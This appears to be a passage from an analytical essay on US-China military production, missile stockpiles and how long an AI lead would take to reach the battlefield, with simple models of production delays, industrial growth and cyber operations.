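The spending figures in this table come from CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, and the factory times are Denain and Rivière's figures for robot factories. *Bare Shelves* (Reisener, 2026) reports the CSIS estimate of Patriot stocks, and The Washington Times (2026) reports the US intelligence estimate of Chinese missiles.

| Measure | United States | China | Kind of figure |
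|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending in 2025 | 3.1% of GDP | 1.7% of GDP, probably far too low | Estimates |
| Time to build a robot factory | Two years or more, as in most Western countries | Usually 10 to 12 months | Estimates |
| Large warships | 1.1 to 1.2 attack submarines a year | Ten years to complete its third aircraft carrier | Past performance |
| Missiles relevant to Taiwan | 700–800 Patriot interceptors left in July 2026 | 900 short-range missiles in early 2026 | Estimates |

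Most of the 900 Chinese missiles can reach Taiwan. At two interceptors per missile, the Patriot interceptors left in July could engage only 350 to 400 of them. US allies have interceptors too, and China would not aim every missile at a target that Patriots defend, but the comparison shows why American planners are worried. China also has longer-range missiles. In December 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had 3,100 ballistic missiles of all kinds, 400 of them intercontinental, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Intel*.

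It is harder to tell how fast China is adding to its missiles. The Star's *Why US Himars missile shortfalls raise stakes* (2026) reports that the Chinese defense industry appears to be working faster than usual. Yet the number of short-range missiles did not change in the year before the April estimate, and some other Chinese missile forces shrank. The factories may be making other weapons or replacing old missiles, or the estimates may be out of date.

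American output should grow a great deal, but not soon. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in April that it could take one to two years to raise production of missiles like the Tomahawk. He thought the Tomahawk stock might not return to its prewar level until 2031.

China also has trouble with complicated weapons. It aims to build six more aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), a summary of the Pentagon's annual report. Its third carrier took ten years. If the next six each took as long, all of them would have to be under construction almost immediately. Satellite images show work on one. Andrew Erickson, an American professor who studies the Chinese navy, calls the plan "a heavy lift indeed" in *Quoted in Asian Military Review*. The Pentagon has also confirmed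 that the first submarine of a new Chinese class sank at the pier while preparing for sea trials. China's ability to build factories quickly may therefore give it more of an advantage in missiles and drones than in large ships.

### A war over Taiwan within two years

*Out of Ammo*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), examines what the United States could have ready if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan within two years. According to the study, China's leaders want to be able to take the island and defeat an American response by 2027. That is a goal for readiness, not a date for an attack, but Doshi and colleagues think the risk is high enough to plan for.

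They conclude that no reform could produce enough submarines, fighters and advanced missiles within two years. The United States still has an undersea advantage and plenty of satellite-guided bombs, but China could jam the signals that guide the bombs.

The study recommends buying "precise mass" instead, meaning cheap drones, missiles and sensors that factories can make in large numbers. One candidate is the LUCAS attack drone, which costs $35,000 and flies about 2,000 km. The Pentagon could order it from several manufacturers at once, much as the United States ordered Liberty ships from many yards. Another program aims for 300,000 short-range drones and a unit cost of $2,300. These would already have to be near the fighting, probably in Taiwan.

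A 2025 law set aside at least $7.7 billion to scale up precise mass, but by August 2026 the Pentagon still had more than 90 percent of its precise-mass funding left to spend. Ninety percent of $7.7 billion would pay for almost 200,000 LUCAS drones, far more than the current manufacturer could build quickly. Doshi and colleagues blame the delay in spending partly on a government shutdown and on arguments within the administration.

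They want the Pentagon to have all the money under contract by the end of 2026 and to put schedule ahead of cost and quality. They also recommend stockpiling parts with long lead times before anyone knows which weapon will need them. Stockpiling would shorten production, much as advance orders did for some missiles sent to Ukraine. Only one of the twelve recommendations is about software such as AI planning tools.

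The authors cite Ukraine as evidence that drone production can grow enough in two years, though they acknowledge that the Pacific needs different weapons. They do not estimate how many such weapons would be needed to stop an invasion. Their advisory group included an employee of Anduril, which makes weapons of this kind, although the authors alone are responsible for the conclusions. The case against relying on advanced missiles is better supported, because a missile that takes three years to deliver cannot arrive in two.

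### How much of an AI lead reaches the field

The argument that production limits an AI lead has four steps:

1. One country gets a more capable AI some months before its rival.
2. The AI quickly produces better designs and plans.
3. The designs become weapons only after a production delay.
4. During that delay the rival may copy the AI, develop its own, or act before the weapons arrive.

Let L be the lead in AI, D₁ the leader's production delay and D₂ the rival's, all in months. The leader's weapons arrive in month D₁. The rival gets equally good AI in month L and its own weapons in month L + D₂. The leader's head start in the field is therefore:

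head start = L + D₂ − D₁

Suppose the United States needs 24 months to turn an AI-made design into a cheap missile. That is roughly how long the Rusty Dagger took from the Air Force's request for proposals to the first deliveries to Ukraine. The table assumes China starts its own version as soon as it has the same AI.

| AI lead | China has the same AI | First US missiles | Chinese missiles, if they also take 24 months | Chinese missiles, if they take 12 months |
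|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 18 |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 24 |
| 36 months | Month 36 | Month 24 | Month 60 | Month 48 |

Only the 36-month lead is long enough for the United States to field the new missiles before China has the same AI. With the shorter leads, China would have 12 to 18 months to study the same problem before the first new missile arrived.

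If the United States and China build weapons equally fast, production time delays the American advantage but does not shorten it. For example, if both take two years to turn an advance in AI into missiles, a six-month lead in AI becomes a six-month lead in missiles two years later. The lead shrinks if China builds faster. If China needed only one year, a six-month American lead in AI would become a six-month Chinese lead in missiles, and a 12-month American lead would disappear.

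This matters more for weapons that take longer to build. The hypothetical program in the first section took 77 months even with AI. If China could complete a similar program in half the time, it would field the weapon about two and a half months before the United States, even if it started 36 months later. There is no good evidence that China can build complex weapons twice as fast. Its advantage in building robot factories may not carry over to these weapons, and its third aircraft carrier was slow to build.

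Delivering first also matters less than the size of the stockpile. If the United States starts production six months before China and makes 1,000 missiles a year to China's 3,000, it has 500 missiles when China starts. China catches up three months later.

### Copying the lead, or acting before it arrives

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks it may be extremely hard to stop a rival from copying a leading country's technology, as he writes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Companies can train their models on the answers of a better one, and engineers can take apart a robot or a chip to copy it. A rival could also steal the model itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, told 80,000 Hours that Chinese theft of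 a leading American model was "quite plausible".

Secrets might become easier to keep once AI does most of the research. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that leaks would then fall sharply, because no human employees would know the important details. The leader's better AI could also defend its computers against theft. But these protections would help keep the AI secret more than the weapons, because an enemy can examine the wreckage of a new missile once it is in use.

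China could also attack before the new American weapons arrive. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes a "window of vulnerability" that will stay open until American stocks recover. An AI lead could make this window more dangerous, because China would have more reason to attack early if it expected to be behind for three years than if it expected to match the United States within six months. A large AI lead might therefore be most dangerous for the United States in the first two years, when China can foresee the military advantage but few of the weapons have been built.

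This assumes that China would know about the lead and expect it to decide a war. A secret lead would neither provoke nor deter an early attack.

### Leads that grow

So far L has been fixed, but an AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap. A six-month lead might grow to equal several years of ordinary progress before the first missile left the factory. By then the leader might have a much better design to build, and the rival's copy of the first design would be out of date. The leader's factories would still need time to switch designs, so the leader would gain most from changes that use the same parts and tooling.

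An industrial lead can grow too. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. With a doubling time of T, the advantage is:

ratio of outputs = 2^(L/T)

If two countries start with equal industries and industry doubles once a year, a six-month head start gives the leader 1.4 times as much industry as the follower, a 12-month head start 2 times as much, and a 36-month head start 8 times as much. If the follower starts with twice as much industry as the leader, a 12-month head start only makes the two equal.

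Davidson considers a case in which growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. He uses the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k determines how fast it grows. Take two economies of size 2 and 1, with k at 0.1 and time in years. After four years the first has grown to 10 and the second to about 1.7, so a twofold advantage has become sixfold. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the advantage would have stayed twofold.

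Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, and the other three-quarters could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. Davidson thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He considers this plausible for the United States, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Eight times a quarter is more than 100 percent, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, or 73 percent of world output.

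The United States and its allies together already account for more than half of world output. As a bloc, they could in principle outgrow China, but no country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly at first. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

None of this would help much in a war within two years, because even in Binder's optimistic model the economy takes several years to double for the first time.

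### Software for existing weapons, and cyber operations

A military can improve weapons it already has by updating their software, without waiting for a factory. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and an update raises the share that hit from 50 to 75 percent. The country can now expect 750 hits. Without the update, it would need 1,500 missiles to expect that many. If the missiles were Patriot interceptors, producing the extra 500 would take more than nine months.

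Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes how quickly this can happen in war. German companies send updates directly to Ukraine based on combat reports, and the Russian makers of the Lancet attack drone respond to problems within weeks. Some of the Lancet changes are to antennas and warheads, so they still need new hardware. Software cannot give a missile more fuel or a sensor it does not have. The benefit of a software improvement also grows with the number of weapons a country holds. If China obtained the same improvement for 3,000 missiles, it would gain 750 hits, compared with the other country's 250.

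Armed forces also have to deploy the better AI. Ruzic reports that Western defense programs typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, and argues that the United States is held back by slow institutions rather than weak technology. A country that leads by six months in the laboratory but takes a year longer to approve updates would be behind in the field. Ruzic believes China adopts commercial technology faster, though he infers this from exercises and published doctrine because the Chinese process is mostly hidden.

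Cyber operations need even less production. An AI that finds a weakness in a network can write an attack that runs in many places at once, so a country can use almost all of its AI lead from the first day. According to Binder, the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking ability.

A cyberattack could also lengthen China's production delay. If it stopped China's missile factories for three months, it would add three months to D₂ and to the American head start. But the attacker first needs access, repairs may be quick, and using an unknown weakness tends to reveal it. China's AI may also find the weakness L months later and close it. Cyber operations make a short AI lead more valuable, but their effects may not last long enough to substitute for missiles in a long war.

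### When the follower has more factories

The same AI can be worth more to the country with more industry. Suppose AI raises the output of any factory by 10 percent. The leader has 100 factories and uses the AI from the start, while its rival has 200 and gets the AI a year later. After t years, the extra output, measured in years of one factory's work, is:

leader: 10t

rival: 20(t − 1)

The two are equal after two years. From then on, the rival has gained more from the AI than the country that developed it.

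Even if the United States leads on AI, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place elsewhere, because advice from AI is most useful alongside workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. For example, American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

That would not necessarily help China. Germany is an American ally, and its factories could supply the American side. China would benefit only if it could buy, copy or develop comparable AI. Davidson thinks China is more likely to lead if the most advanced AI requires a huge industrial buildout.

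In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. Such a state might be able to direct money and land to new factories more easily, but China would still have to solve problems that government orders can't fix, such as a propellant that fails its tests. They also argue that having twice a rival's GDP could eventually be worth 30 years of technological advantage. That would be far longer than any AI lead in the table above, but it depends on the larger economy turning its output into research and weapons.

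### What the two governments seem to believe

American policy tries to protect both kinds of lead. Export controls on AI chips make sense if the government thinks an AI lead is valuable and can last. Its military budget suggests it doesn't expect AI to make up for a shortage of missiles. The fiscal 2027 request would raise defense spending to about 4.6 percent of GDP. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to speed up missile production. In August the Deputy Secretary of War asked manufacturers for "significantly faster, more aggressive delivery schedules".

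The Pentagon also seems to be moving toward weapons it can build sooner. Munitions costing less than $600,000 each make up 49 percent of the units in its fiscal 2027 request, and that share should exceed 70 percent by fiscal 2031, according to CSIS. The unspent money for precise mass shows that spending can lag far behind such plans.

Chinese policy seems to put more weight on using AI throughout industry and the armed forces. Ruzic points to the state's power to set common AI standards and to military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving commercial technology into military use. He also cites articles in the Chinese military's newspaper that propose wearing down an enemy's ability to decide and act. In his reading, they treat slow Western reviews of AI decisions as a weakness to exploit.

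Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it is hard to call the competition a race, because the two countries have very different goals for AI. If he is right, China may care more about how quickly its factories can use AI that is good enough than about closing the entire American lead.

Both governments are still planning large ships that will take many years to build. China wants six new carriers by 2035, and the United States could buy its next class of attack submarine as early as 2040. These plans suggest that neither government expects AI to make such ships useless soon, though the plans may also reflect habit and the interests of navies and shipyards.
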